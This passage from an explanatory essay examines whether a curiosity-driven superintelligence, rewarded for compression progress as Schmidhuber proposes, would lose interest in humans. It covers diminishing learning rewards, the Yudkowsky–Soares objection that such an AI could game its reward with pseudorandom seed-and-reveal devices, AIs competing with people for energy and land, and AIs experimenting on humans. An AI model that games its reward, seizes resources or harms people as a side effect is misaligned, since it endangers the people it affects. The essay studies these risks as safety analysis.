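The figure of a million is invented, and a full description of humanity would surely need far more parameters. A larger *k* delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, because the yield depends on the ratio of *n* to *k*. A source with a billion parameters yields 0.0072 bits after 100 billion observations, the same as a bent coin after 100 tosses. A superintelligence might gather observations quickly. If one observation were a day in one person's life, the world's population would produce 100 billion of them in about two weeks.

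The reward from sources in the power-law class declines more slowly. If *S*₁ grows as the square root of *n*, a hundred times as much data makes the reward per observation only ten times smaller. Such a source can still be less rewarding at first, as Bialek and colleagues point out. If its total in bits were exactly √*n*, that total would take roughly 600 trillion observations to overtake the total for the source with a million parameters.

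### The assumptions behind these rates

Besides an unchanging source, the *k*/(2*n*) rate requires that the agent's model be able to represent the true rules. Different parameter values must lead to different predictions, because redundant parameters give the agent nothing extra to learn. The observations may depend on one another, but once the agent knows the parameters, very old observations must not keep improving its predictions without limit. The agent must also use its data efficiently, because an agent that doesn't will gain less from its early observations and may have more to gain later.

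Most importantly, the number of observations must be large compared with the model's flexibility, which usually means that *n* is much greater than *k*. Bialek and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong with only one parameter, the frequency of a wave. If the agent allows for very high frequencies, some rapidly oscillating wave will fit almost any small set of points, so the agent may keep a badly wrong estimate while seeming to learn nothing from new data. Once there are enough points to rule out the false solutions, its estimate jumps to the right value. An agent can therefore seem to have stopped learning from a source just before it learns a great deal. An AI might make this mistake about people if it had seen too little of them relative to how complicated they are.

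The calculation also leaves out the length of the model. This is reasonable for a neural network of fixed size, which is Schmidhuber's example of an improving compressor. If the agent has to count the bits in its parameters, it earns less reward, because more accurate parameters need more digits, and in the long run the extra digits add about as many bits as they save. The agent is then rewarded for discovering a new kind of regularity, but not for measuring a known one more precisely.

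### Three ways around the limits

In the second spin chain, the strength changes every 400,000 spins, and the observer has to learn it again. Learning each new strength yields about 9 bits of reward, since half the base-2 logarithm of 400,000 is 9.3. The reward still declines between changes, but each change renews it, so the long-run average stays at about 0.00002 bits per spin.

The rate is low because only one number changes. If a thousand independent numbers changed each time, it would be about a thousand times higher. For people, the rate depends on how much of an accurate description of them goes out of date, and how often. A new fashion may change very little of it, while a new technology or religion may change a lot. But the agent can also learn how the changes work. The strengths in the chain all come from the same bell curve, so an experienced observer knows which values are likely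 and only has to find the new one. Similarly, an AI that had studied a thousand fashions might learn little from the next.

Finzi and colleagues show that when an observer has more computing time, its best description of some data gets shorter or stays the same. An AI that upgrades itself may therefore find patterns in human records that it had dismissed as random, and its interest may return.

More computing power can also leave an agent with less to learn. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells follows a few simple rules and produces shapes that move and collide. An observer with limited computing power benefits from learning the kinds of shapes and how each behaves. An observer with unlimited power can run the rules directly and doesn't need this knowledge. An AI able to simulate people in enough detail might likewise have little use for psychology. Upgrades can bring an AI closer to the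 limit on how far a fixed record can be compressed, but they don't change that limit.

**Actions that open new kinds of data.** In 2010 Schmidhuber distinguished two ways for an agent to earn reward. It can find a better way to compress the data it already has, or it can act to produce new data to learn from. He imagines a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent soon learns all it can from each red box, but it can also learn a simple policy, to keep opening new red boxes. Its reward then stays level until the red boxes run out.

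Humanity might be like a long row of red boxes if each person or culture has patterns that the others lack. But if an agent could learn most of what the thousandth person has to teach from the first 999, humanity is more like a single source, and the declining rates apply to it. An agent might also fill boxes of its own.

### Boredom depends on the alternatives

None of these formulas gives a reward of exactly zero for a source with *k* parameters, so an agent that waited for the reward to reach zero would never leave. Schmidhuber's agent leaves before then, because it also gets bored with data that would take more effort to compress than other data would.

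Suppose first that every source available to the AI is unchanging and has a fixed number of parameters. Humanity has a million, and all the other sources together have 999 million. If the AI studied only the other sources, the reward from each further unit of effort would fall until studying people offered more. An AI that maximises its total reward will therefore divide its effort so that one more unit brings the same reward from every source. With rewards of *k*/(2*n*), this happens when the effort spent on each source is proportional to its number of parameters. People get 0.1% of the AI's effort indefinitely, however well it knows them, and for a superintelligence that could still be a great deal of attention.

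Now suppose one of the other sources belongs to the power-law class. Its yield falls more slowly, so the AI devotes a growing share of its effort to it. The AI never stops studying people, but the share of effort it spends on them shrinks towards zero.

Finally, suppose that another source, like an endless row of red boxes, always yields 0.01 nats for the effort of one observation. The AI will study people only while *k*/(2*n*) is above 0.01. With a million parameters, it stops after 50 million observations, even though what it could still learn about people has no upper limit. After that, it has no curiosity-based reason to return unless people change, the AI changes or the other source runs out.

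| The best alternative to people | What happens to the AI's attention to people |
|---|---|
| Other unchanging sources with fixed numbers of parameters | A constant share, in proportion to *k* |
| A source whose total grows as a power of *n* | A share that shrinks towards zero |
| A source with a steady yield of 0.01 nats | None after 50 million observations |

The last row would change if people kept offering new material worth more than 0.01 nats per observation, because the AI would then have no reason to leave. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't make a curious AI abandon people. It also needs a better source that lasts. Nature may not be one, since an AI could in time learn the laws of physics and most of what follows from them. New data that the AI designs for itself is a more likely candidate.

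## 2009 to 2010: Objections about manufactured novelty and minds without boredom

An AI that wanted new data to compress might not have to design anything complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Schmidhuber had just given a talk on compression progress. In its live coverage of the talk, The New Atlantis (2009) noted his example of a caricature artist who he said could capture President Obama's face in five lines.

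Yudkowsky described his reply in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk. He granted that science helps an agent compress what it observes, but said that an agent could do much better with a machine that encrypts a stream of digits and then reveals the key. He and Soares repeated the objection in 2025 in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It. Their version uses devices that expand a short random number, called a seed, into a long, complicated output and then reveal the seed.

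Yudkowsky and Soares say that Schmidhuber expected an AI seeking simple explanations to value humans as a source of science and art. The New Atlantis's notes on the talk contain no such prediction. The objection applies to compression progress as a goal whether or not Schmidhuber made the prediction.

### One cycle of the trick

Suppose that the seed has 128 bits and the output has a billion.

1. The device draws a seed from physical noise and hides it, even from the AI that built the device.
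2. A pseudorandom generator expands the seed into a billion bits, which the AI records. It can't find any pattern in them, so they add a billion bits to the description length of its history.
3. The device displays the seed. The AI replaces the billion bits with the seed and an instruction to run the generator.

The AI has saved 1,000,000,000 − 128 = 999,999,872 bits, or slightly less in the first cycle, when it must also store the generator, which might take 10,000 bits. The device then draws another seed.

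The source with a million unknown parameters in the previous section yielded half a million bits each time the number of observations doubled. One cycle of the device yields as many bits as 2,000 of those doublings. The device doesn't break the limit on what an agent can gain from a fixed record, because each cycle adds a new record whose description is long at first and very short by the end.

A laptop can generate a billion pseudorandom bits in well under a second, so the pace depends on how fast the AI can take them in. At 100,000 bits per second, Schmidhuber's figure for human experience, a cycle would last almost three hours. But data from any other source would have to come through the same senses, and the device lets the AI compress away more than 99.9999% of the bits it records. If learning about people eventually let the AI compress away a tenth of the bits it recorded about them,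 it would have to watch people ten times as long for the same reward. The tenth is an invented figure, and probably too high. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the devices could satisfy the AI's goal thousands or millions of times as fast as people could.

The AI isn't tampering with its reward signal here. By the theory's own measure, it makes a huge discovery in every cycle.

Yudkowsky doesn't predict that an AI would build exactly these devices. He argues that people who propose a goal for an AI tend not to see what would satisfy it best. If a human can think of something that satisfies the goal better than keeping people around, a superintelligence with that goal would do at least as well, perhaps in a way that no human has thought of. If Anyone Builds It compares this with an experiment from the late 1970s, in which Michael Wade and colleagues selected whole groups of beetles for slow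 population growth. Some beetles came to lay fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up and some became cannibals that preferred larvae, whereas one might have hoped they would eat with restraint. The experiment concerns evolution rather than AI, but it is a real case of a process reaching its target in a way that people would not have chosen.

### Charging for time

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits a similar objection to Steve Rayhawk, who raised it with him privately in 2009. In Rayhawk's version, a seed of *n* bits produces 2ⁿ bits of output, so the number of bits saved by compression can be as large as one likes. Looks noticed that the trick depends on how the agent weighs a description's running time.

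Before the device reveals its seed, the AI could already describe the output with a short program that tries every possible seed until one produces the right opening digits, then prints the rest. About 128 opening digits are enough to identify the seed. This program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but if running time doesn't count, it is as good a description as any, so the AI gains nothing from seeing the seed.

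Another option is to add one bit each time the running time doubles, roughly as Schmidhuber's "speed prior" does. Looks calculates that the seed then saves about log *n* bits, or 7 bits for a 128-bit seed, assuming an output of 2ⁿ bits. Printing that much takes so long that the search adds little. With only a billion bits to print, the search takes up a larger share of the running time, and the seed saves about 105 bits. The table leaves out the generator, which the AI already knows.

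| How the AI treats running time | Bits before it sees the seed | Bits afterwards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | about 128 | 128 | about 0 |
| One bit per doubling | about 263 | about 158 | about 105 |
| Rejects programs it can't finish running | 1,000,000,000 | 128 | 999,999,872 |

The first two rules block the loophole. But Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power, and Looks points out that such agents can't search through all the seeds. These agents belong in the last row.

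A superintelligence would have more computing power, though it could also choose a longer seed. Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that an ideal one-kilogram computer could perform 10⁵¹ operations per second. At a thousand operations per seed, that computer could try every 128-bit seed in less than a nanosecond. But by Lloyd's figures, the visible universe could have performed only about 2⁴⁰⁶ operations since the Big Bang, too few to try every 500-bit seed one by one. A quantum search needs only about the square root of the number of trials, so a cautious AI might use 1,000 bits, which would still save 999,999,000 bits per cycle. This assumes that there is no faster way to crack the generator than searching its seeds, which cryptographers haven't proved.

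Designers could instead penalize the AI for the effort it spends earning its reward. This would make matters worse for people, because running the generator takes very little computation, while working out why people behave as they do may take a great deal.

### Paying only for the AI's own discoveries

The device displayed the seed, so the AI didn't work it out. One could therefore reward only regularities that the AI finds for itself. *Coherence Progress*, by Schaul, Pape and colleagues including Schmidhuber, provides the necessary distinction by splitting compression progress into a part that comes from new data and a part that comes from changes in the compressor.

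They measure the first part with a compressor that does not learn, by checking how much more coherent a collection of data becomes when a new item is added. In one test, they started with Wikipedia's article on humans and repeatedly added the animal article that raised this measure most. The first choices were the chimpanzee, the hippopotamus, the jaguar and the leopard. The procedure never chose a scrambled article, an empty one or a repeat.

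A revealed seed is new data. If the AI earned reward only for changes in its compressor, it would earn reward for learning how the generator works, but not for each new seed. This blocks the version of the trick that Yudkowsky described. However, the AI could build devices that never reveal their seeds but use guessable ones, such as 40 random bits followed by 88 zeros. That leaves about a trillion possibilities, which a computer testing a billion per second would get through in 18 minutes. The AI would then have found the regularity itself, without any new data, and could earn nearly a billion bits of reward.

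The repair also changes the theory, because an AI would no longer be rewarded for explanations it learns from others. A student who reads Newton's law of gravity in a textbook hasn't discovered it, although it makes the student's earlier observations much easier to compress. An AI under this rule would have less reason to read human books or talk to people, and learning from people is among the better reasons for a curious AI to keep humans around.

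### Would a good learner get bored of the trick?

A defender of Schmidhuber might answer that the AI would learn to expect the trick and lose interest. Whether this is right depends on what counts as the compressor.

Looks treats the compressor as a program that reproduces one particular history. The program needs each new seed, so each seed improves it and brings a reward. The AI may know that another seed is coming, but this doesn't help it predict the digits. Expecting a reward doesn't make the reward smaller either, as Schmidhuber's red boxes show.

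If the compressor is instead a general method that receives the whole history and can use later data to encode earlier data, then after a few cycles it will contain a rule for using any seed that appears. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history, which by then includes the seed. Both compressors contain the rule, so they produce the same short description and the reward is about zero. On this reading, the defender is right about revealed seeds, and the formula doesn't need to change.

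But the same reading makes individual people less rewarding too. Suppose the AI already knows how divorce affects families, and then learns that a certain couple divorced in 1987. This fact may explain hundreds of puzzling letters in its records, but the AI would get no reward for learning it, because its compressor already had the rule. The AI would be rewarded only for finding new kinds of regularity, and people probably provide far fewer of those than new facts.

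The working machines mostly avoid the problem in another way. Each new seed raises their prediction errors again, and as long as increases in error are subtracted from the reward, a complete cycle brings no net reward. But human renewal would bring no net reward either, because when people changed, the AI would lose as much from the new errors as it later gained by correcting them. If the machine ignored the minus sign on increases in error, as Chartouny and colleagues recommend for other reasons, both human change and new seeds would bring a net reward again.

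### Weighting what matters

Looks proposes weighting the data so that compressing pseudorandom output would earn no reward, while compressing books or images of human faces would earn some. He admits that this is less elegant than the original principle, but thinks it may be more practical. He also thinks it fits people better, since they care much more about faces and relationships than about arbitrary strings.

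This blocks the loophole only if the weights distinguish real human data from imitations. An AI rewarded for compressing faces could build a device that generates a million artificial faces from a short seed. In the MIRI talk, Yudkowsky describes a general pattern in which designers forbid an unwanted strategy and a more capable system finds a similar one that the ban doesn't cover.

Weights also don't stop diminishing returns. In the previous section's example, the AI left people after 50 million observations because another source offered a steady 0.01 nats. If designers multiplied the reward from people by 1,000, the AI would leave after 50 billion. To keep it longer, they would need even larger weights, or a weight of zero on everything else. Either would in effect give the AI a preference for humans.

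### Impatience

Looks's other caveat is about how agents value delayed rewards. Economists usually assume that an agent values a reward *r* due after *t* units of time at *r*γᵗ, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Experiments suggest that humans and many animals value it at something closer to *r*/(1 + *t*), which is called hyperbolic discounting.

Under the second formula, preferences can reverse as time passes. For example, an agent might choose between 10 points on one day and 15 points on the next. Ten days before the first reward, the two are worth 0.91 and 1.25, so the agent prefers to wait for the 15. When the first day comes, they are worth 10 and 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. With a constant γ, the ratio between the two values stays the same, so the preference does not reverse.

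Looks infers that people are bad at pacing their own discoveries. Someone viewing a complex painting may take the easiest insights first and get less pleasure overall. He thinks this is why people prefer experiences that limit how fast they can consume them, even when a more patient agent could get more from something else.

This is a claim about humans, and an AI need not discount the future as they do. If it did, it might rush through the easy lessons about people and neglect slower ones that would teach it more. Impatience wouldn't protect people from the devices' competition either. An AI that disliked waiting for a billion bits could use outputs of a million bits instead. It would then see a seed a thousand times as often and lose only about 0.01% of its savings.

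### Exploring without a drive to explore

The objections so far concern an AI that wants compression progress for its own sake. Earlier in 2009, Yudkowsky had argued in *In Praise of Boredom* that a capable AI need not want novelty at all. Humans evolved boredom because it made their ancestors explore, and now they value new experiences for their own sake. Other minds might explore only when exploring served another goal. His example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It would do a lot of research at first to find better methods. As the research yielded less, it would move its resources into production and use the best known method over and over.

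If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* develops this with a concept from decision theory, the value of information. This is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before deciding than by deciding now. Suppose an AI can build a factory with robots, which is worth 100 units to it, or ask the local people to help, which is worth 160 if they cooperate and 60 if they don't, with equal odds. If it must decide now, it asks for help and expects 110. If it could first find out how they would respond, it would get 160 half the time and use the robots otherwise, for an average of 130. The information is worth 20 units, so the AI should spend up to 20 on studying the people.

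Once the AI has the answer, studying humans further has no value for this decision, even if it still understands very little about them. If the robots were worth 200, the AI would have had no reason to study humans in the first place.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculation could replace curiosity in an AI, despite the objection that nobody knows in advance which odd facts will prove useful. A person who pokes at a discoloured patch of ground for no reason occasionally finds treasure. They say an AI could notice from past cases that such investigations sometimes turn up something useful, and set aside time for them whenever they take few resources. It could also refine this policy much faster than evolution refined human curiosity.

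In one illustration of how exploration ends, an AI that controls a billion galaxies wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe, so it spends a million years and the resources of one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When further improvements become negligible, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. This isn't a mistake, because the AI's preferences don't penalise repetition.

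They think this kind of calculation would most likely take the place of curiosity in a superintelligence, though they concede that this isn't guaranteed. An AI rewarded for exploring during training might acquire its own exploratory instincts, which would probably differ from human curiosity.

They also suggest that an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with something more efficient. This seems plausible if curiosity is one drive among several and gets in the way of the others, but less plausible if the AI's only final goal is learning progress. On the same page, they argue that an AI devoted to making titanium cubes would refuse to become one that pursued happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a purely curious AI would refuse to give up its curiosity.

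### Is boredom useful to every agent?

A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* objected that boredom is a universal instrumental value, useful to agents with almost any goal. An agent searching a large space of possibilities does badly if it keeps sampling the same spot, so an efficient searcher moves on, which is the main outward sign of boredom. The paperclip AI repeats itself only because Yudkowsky's example assumes that it has nothing left to find. Reaching that point could take a very long time in a universe with a great deal left to try, and even longer if rivals kept inventing new strategies.

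The commenter is right that the repetitive stage might be far off. But the two sides largely agree that a capable agent explores while exploring helps, and then stops. They disagree mainly about whether such an agent's future would be as worthless as Yudkowsky thinks. Universal boredom of this kind is not much comfort for people, because it would make an AI abandon unproductive research, which could include studying humans.

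Even an AI that valued novelty for its own sake might not share human standards of what is new. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who tire of things more easily than humans do and might watch one person for one day, then never look at the rest of humanity. Other aliens might treat a slightly different shade of colour as a new experience. An AI like the second group could find people endlessly novel, but it could find small changes in colour just as novel.

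### Two different reasons to leave people

The seed-and-reveal objection makes step 3 of the saturation argument so strong that step 2 hardly matters. A purely curious AI might stop studying people while it still had nearly everything to learn about them, or never start. The objection also weakens the earlier qualification about a small lasting share of attention, because a second device rewards the AI as much as the first. More devices need more matter and energy, which could bring the AI into conflict with people.

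The argument from *In Praise of Boredom* and *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* instead rejects step 1. If the AI has no drive to learn for its own sake, its attention to people depends on whether knowing more about them would improve its decisions. It would have no use for Yudkowsky's devices, because learning a random seed wouldn't improve any decision. It could ignore people who still had much to teach it, and keep watching people it found entirely predictable as long as they could interfere with its plans.

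## 2011 to 2018: Schmidhuber's forecast that AIs will lose interest in humans

Schmidhuber expects superintelligent AIs to lose interest in people, and he considers this good news. Between 2015 and 2018 he told Reddit users, journalists and Elon Musk that AIs would have little reason to harm humans because they would be busy with other things. His theory of compression progress supports his prediction about lost interest much more strongly than his claim about safety.

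### How the forecast took shape

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), Schmidhuber answered emailed questions about the dangers of AI from a contributor to the forum LessWrong, and didn't mention boredom. He rated the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity as "Low for the next few months." He also quoted one of his own papers, where he had written that all attempts to allow only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He reasoned that once someone published a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many people would give their AIs many different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. The laws of physics and the supply of resources would determine which AIs multiplied, and the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good.

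By March 2015 he had a more hopeful answer. In the Reddit session excerpted in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he still saw no lasting way to control systems much smarter than humans, but he hoped there would be few conflicts with them. He wrote that politicians are interested in other politicians, and goats in other goats, because they can compete and collaborate. Superintelligent AIs, he argued, would likewise be interested mostly in other superintelligent AIs. He added that humans are much smarter than ants but don't exterminate them, "except for the few that invade our homes".

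He used the same comparison in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG. That April, The Guardian published Oltermann's interview with him, *Jürgen Schmidhuber on the robot future* (2017), with a headline about robots paying as much attention to us as we do to ants. In December, Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs would be strongly interested in us only until they understood life and civilisation. The headline of that interview, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), therefore describes an earlier stage of the same forecast than The Guardian's headline does.

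In 2018, Schmidhuber said he had talked to Musk for hours and tried to calm his fears by telling him that AIs would eventually "lose interest in humans", according to Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*. Musk later concluded the opposite, that humans would stay interesting enough for an AI to keep.

Schmidhuber gave a fuller version in December 2018, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*. At first, he said, AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, and would want to understand them completely. Once they did, they would "lose interest", as anybody does with things they understand. In the long run, he said, this would give humans "protection through lack of interest".

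### Understanding and shared goals

Schmidhuber says AIs would pay little attention to people, both because understanding ends curiosity and because beings attend mainly to those who share their goals. He often does not separate these two reasons.

Only the claim about understanding follows from a reward for learning progress. An agent with that reward would study a frog, a rival AI or a volcano for as long as there was enough to learn from it, whether or not the two shared any goals.

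The two claims also imply different behaviour. If curiosity drives attention, AIs will study people intensely and then stop. If shared goals drive it, AIs might ignore people from the start, or watch them for centuries because they control power stations or could build rival AIs. Schmidhuber mentions only shared goals in the BCG interview, so its readers would have no reason to expect a period of fascination.

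Schmidhuber's examples show a loose tendency at best. Most people care more about other people than about ants, but some entomologists spend their careers studying ants, and farmers watch their cattle more closely than they watch most humans. Both groups pay attention because they can learn or gain something.

Schmidhuber acknowledged to The Hindu that shared goals can lead to love or to war. Two parents who want their child to thrive can both succeed, but two companies that want the same oil field can't both own it. AIs and humans could compete in the same way if both needed the same land or electricity, even if they didn't resemble each other. The claim about shared goals is therefore reassuring only if AIs don't want what humans need.

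On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber came closer to joining the two claims. He said the most interesting sources of information for AIs would be other AIs. This claim is about learning and doesn't require the AIs to share any goals. It supports step 3 of the saturation argument, since AIs that kept changing might provide far more new things to learn than people do.

### The argument from resources in space

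Schmidhuber expects AIs to find the energy and materials they need away from Earth. He told Lex Fridman that the rest of the solar system gets 2 billion times more solar energy than Earth. That figure is about right, because Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. He also wrote on Reddit that Earth's oxygen makes many robots rust, and that the asteroid belt has plenty of material for robot factories.

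Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs would emigrate and be far away from humans. But he expects AI minds to travel by radio, and transmitting a program leaves the original in place unless someone deletes it. AIs could therefore spread through the solar system and still keep everything they had on Earth.

The abundance of resources in space also doesn't make Earth worthless. An AI that runs the seed-and-reveal devices from the previous section, and gets the same reward from every unit of energy, would choose between Earth and the asteroid belt by where energy was easier to collect. Eventually that might be space. At the beginning it would probably be Earth, because nearly all existing power stations, mines and chip factories are here.

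AIs could also do harm from a distance. Oltermann reports that Schmidhuber imagines heat-resistant robots working much closer to the Sun. Enough solar collectors there would darken Earth. The AIs would give up only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Even slight concern for humans would be reason enough to do this, but AIs with no interest in humans would lack that concern.

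### Hawking's anthill

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to make nearly the opposite point to Schmidhuber's. He was not replying to Schmidhuber but answering a teacher whose classes kept discussing the *Terminator* films. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. Hawking argued that the danger from AI was competence rather than malice. His example was a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill in the area anyway. He repeated the example in his last book, as the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) shows.

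Schmidhuber and Hawking both rejected the idea that AIs would hate people, but they disagreed about whether the absence of hostility is enough to keep people safe. Schmidhuber argued that AIs' lack of interest in humans would protect them. In Hawking's example, an engineer who isn't curious about ants and doesn't compete with them still floods their nest to generate electricity.

Hawking also gave a reason to expect AIs to have such projects. Citing Omohundro, he said an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire more resources whatever its final goal, because both would help it achieve that goal. Humans could then lose resources they depended on.

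One of Schmidhuber's examples supports Hawking. When The Hindu asked whether humans could die out like the Neanderthals, he said no, and pointed out that there are still lots of frogs. He then conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species they didn't know existed. Humans' lack of interest in those species did not protect them.

Schmidhuber also observes that all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the humans. This is some evidence that a species can flourish beside a more intelligent one that mostly ignores it. But ants are small, breed quickly and can live on scraps, whereas people need farmland, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures. In this respect, people may be more like the large animals that have lost their habitat to farms. The total weight of ants also doesn't show how many individual nests humans destroy.

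The number of AIs matters too. Schmidhuber told Lex Fridman to expect trillions of different types, competing in niches that quickly appear and disappear. If there were a trillion types and only one in a million wanted something on Earth, a million types would still want it. People would need protection from those AIs even if all the others were indifferent. By his 2011 argument, competition would also favour AIs whose goals helped them multiply, and leaving an inhabited planet alone might be a disadvantage. Other AIs might defend Earth, but they would need a reason.

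### While the fascination lasts

Schmidhuber promised protection "at least in the long run". Until then, AIs would be trying to understand life completely, and being studied could be dangerous, as the blogger Scott Alexander later argued in reply to Musk.

An agent rewarded for learning progress will experiment whenever experiments teach it more than watching does. The robot dog in the Playground Experiment learned about its toys by biting and bashing them. An AI studying how people respond to hunger, isolation or the collapse of a government might learn fastest by causing them. Schmidhuber's formula rewards the bits saved and has no term for harm to the subject.

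Explaining to The Hindu how AIs might learn moral values, Schmidhuber said that parents let children explore but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. His example also shows a risk of curiosity, since the ants would be safer if the child were less curious. They depend on an adult who can make the child stop, but Schmidhuber had said on Reddit that humans would have no lasting control over much smarter systems.

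A fascinated AI that planned ahead would have some reason to be careful. Killing everyone would end its supply of new data, and constant interference would make it hard to learn how people normally behave, which is why biologists often watch animals from hiding. But this caution would protect humanity as a whole much more than any one person, because an experiment that killed a thousand people would remove only about one in eight million of the population.

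The period just after an AI loses interest in people could be worse for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI takes one year to learn most of what it can from people and thirty years to build industries in space that don't depend on Earth. For 29 years, curiosity would give it no reason to keep people around, and it would still compete with them for power and materials. Faster learning would lengthen this period unless the AI could also build faster.

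### Later versions of the forecast

Schmidhuber has since kept the main parts of the forecast. According to the summary of *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a podcast episode from August 2023, he saw humankind as a possible stepping stone to spacefaring machine life that might have little interest in humanity. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave in November 2024, he again predicted that AIs with their own goals would go into space, where most of the matter and energy is.

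In the same talk, though, he imagined their curiosity about humans lasting much longer. Even after almost all intelligence had moved outside human brains, AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they had emerged from human civilisation. Only the historians among them would want to understand all the details.

This interest would not necessarily protect living people. AIs could study most of their origins from archives, just as historians study ancient Rome though no ancient Romans are alive. The archives are also fixed, so AIs could get only a limited total reward from compressing them.

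Scarfe's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) is a podcast interview released that January but filmed earlier. According to its description, Schmidhuber thinks AI scientists will be motivated to protect life rather than harm it, but will be more interested in each other and in expanding into space. A fuller list of contents from Scarfe mentions "AI's protective instincts". The wording is the show's, but if it reflects Schmidhuber's view, it adds to the forecast, because AIs that wanted to protect life would have a reason to build the dam somewhere else, which lack of interest alone doesn't give them.

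Curiosity could give AIs a weak version of this motive. Schmidhuber told Lex Fridman that ours may be the first civilisation in the part of the universe we can reliably observe. If so, life on Earth might be the only example AIs could study, and they could never be certain they had learned everything from it. Destroying it would be irreversible, and keeping some of it would take very few resources. But stored genomes, detailed recordings and a small reserve might be enough for study, and eight billion people would be far more than the AIs needed.

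## 2011 to 2026: Systems that create their own tasks and worlds

Step 3 of the saturation argument requires sources that teach an AI more than people do, and the AI might make these sources itself. The seed-and-reveal device is an artificial example because it produces compression progress without teaching the AI any skill. Since 2011, researchers have also designed systems that invent their own problems and become more capable by solving them. Several of these systems work, though they have tended to stall or repeat themselves.

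### PowerPlay and POET

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a program that keeps looking for the simplest task it can't yet do. It searches for a new task and a change to its own problem-solving program, the solver, at the same time, whereas an ordinary search algorithm starts with a task and looks only for a solution. PowerPlay accepts a new task and the change to the solver if it can show that the old solver fails at the task and that the changed solver can do both the new task and every task accepted before.

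PowerPlay looks for a new task together with a change to the solver that lets it do that task. It favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so the first tasks may be as trivial as copying the input. Once the solver can copy any input, copying no longer counts as a new task, and PowerPlay has to find a different kind of task. An old task can count as new if it has a tighter limit on time or memory, so finding a more efficient method is also progress.

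The main result is a guarantee that after a thousand tasks the solver can do all thousand, so the system gains nothing by forgetting a skill and relearning it. To ensure this, it may spend most of its time checking old skills. But the conditions don't require the tasks to have anything in common. One of Schmidhuber's examples of a simple task is to answer a particular input pattern with a particular output pattern. With enough storage, a system could keep memorising arbitrary pairs of patterns for a very long time.

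Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let obstacle courses and simulated two-legged walkers develop together. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

1. It makes new courses by randomly altering those that their walkers can already cross. The alterations change the gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness of the ground.
2. It discards new courses that are too hard or too easy, meaning that the walker scores below 50 or above 300 points. It gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
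3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It tries the walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a walker if another does better.

The researchers trained new walkers directly on each of three courses that POET had generated and solved, which had wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps. A score of 230 counts as solving a course, but the best of five attempts on each scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling.

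The exchanges in step 4 explain part of POET's success. One walker had learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up, and 3,000 further rounds of training hardly changed its gait. A copy of it on a course with small stumps kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved this copy back to flat ground, the copy went on to score 349, against 309 for the crouching walker. With the exchanges turned off, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses. A source can therefore seem exhausted when the learner is stuck, and experience elsewhere can make it worth studying again.

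### New and learnable, but to whom?

An open-ended environment keeps producing tasks or worlds that are both new and learnable to an observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made this idea precise. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item number *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The source is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, a harder item always lies further ahead:

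$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more items always makes a later one easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In a table of prediction errors, the numbers then rise from left to right and fall from top to bottom. The numbers below are invented.

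| Items seen so far | Error on item 10 | Error on item 20 | Error on item 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 5 | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| 9 | 10 | 30 | 55 |

A television showing static fails the test because it stops being novel once the observer has learned that the dots are random. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

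Whether a system's output is new and learnable depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and learnable, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. An observer who knew the perfect strategy for Go would never be surprised by AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman play by competing against itself. An average player would be surprised but would at some point stop learning from its games.

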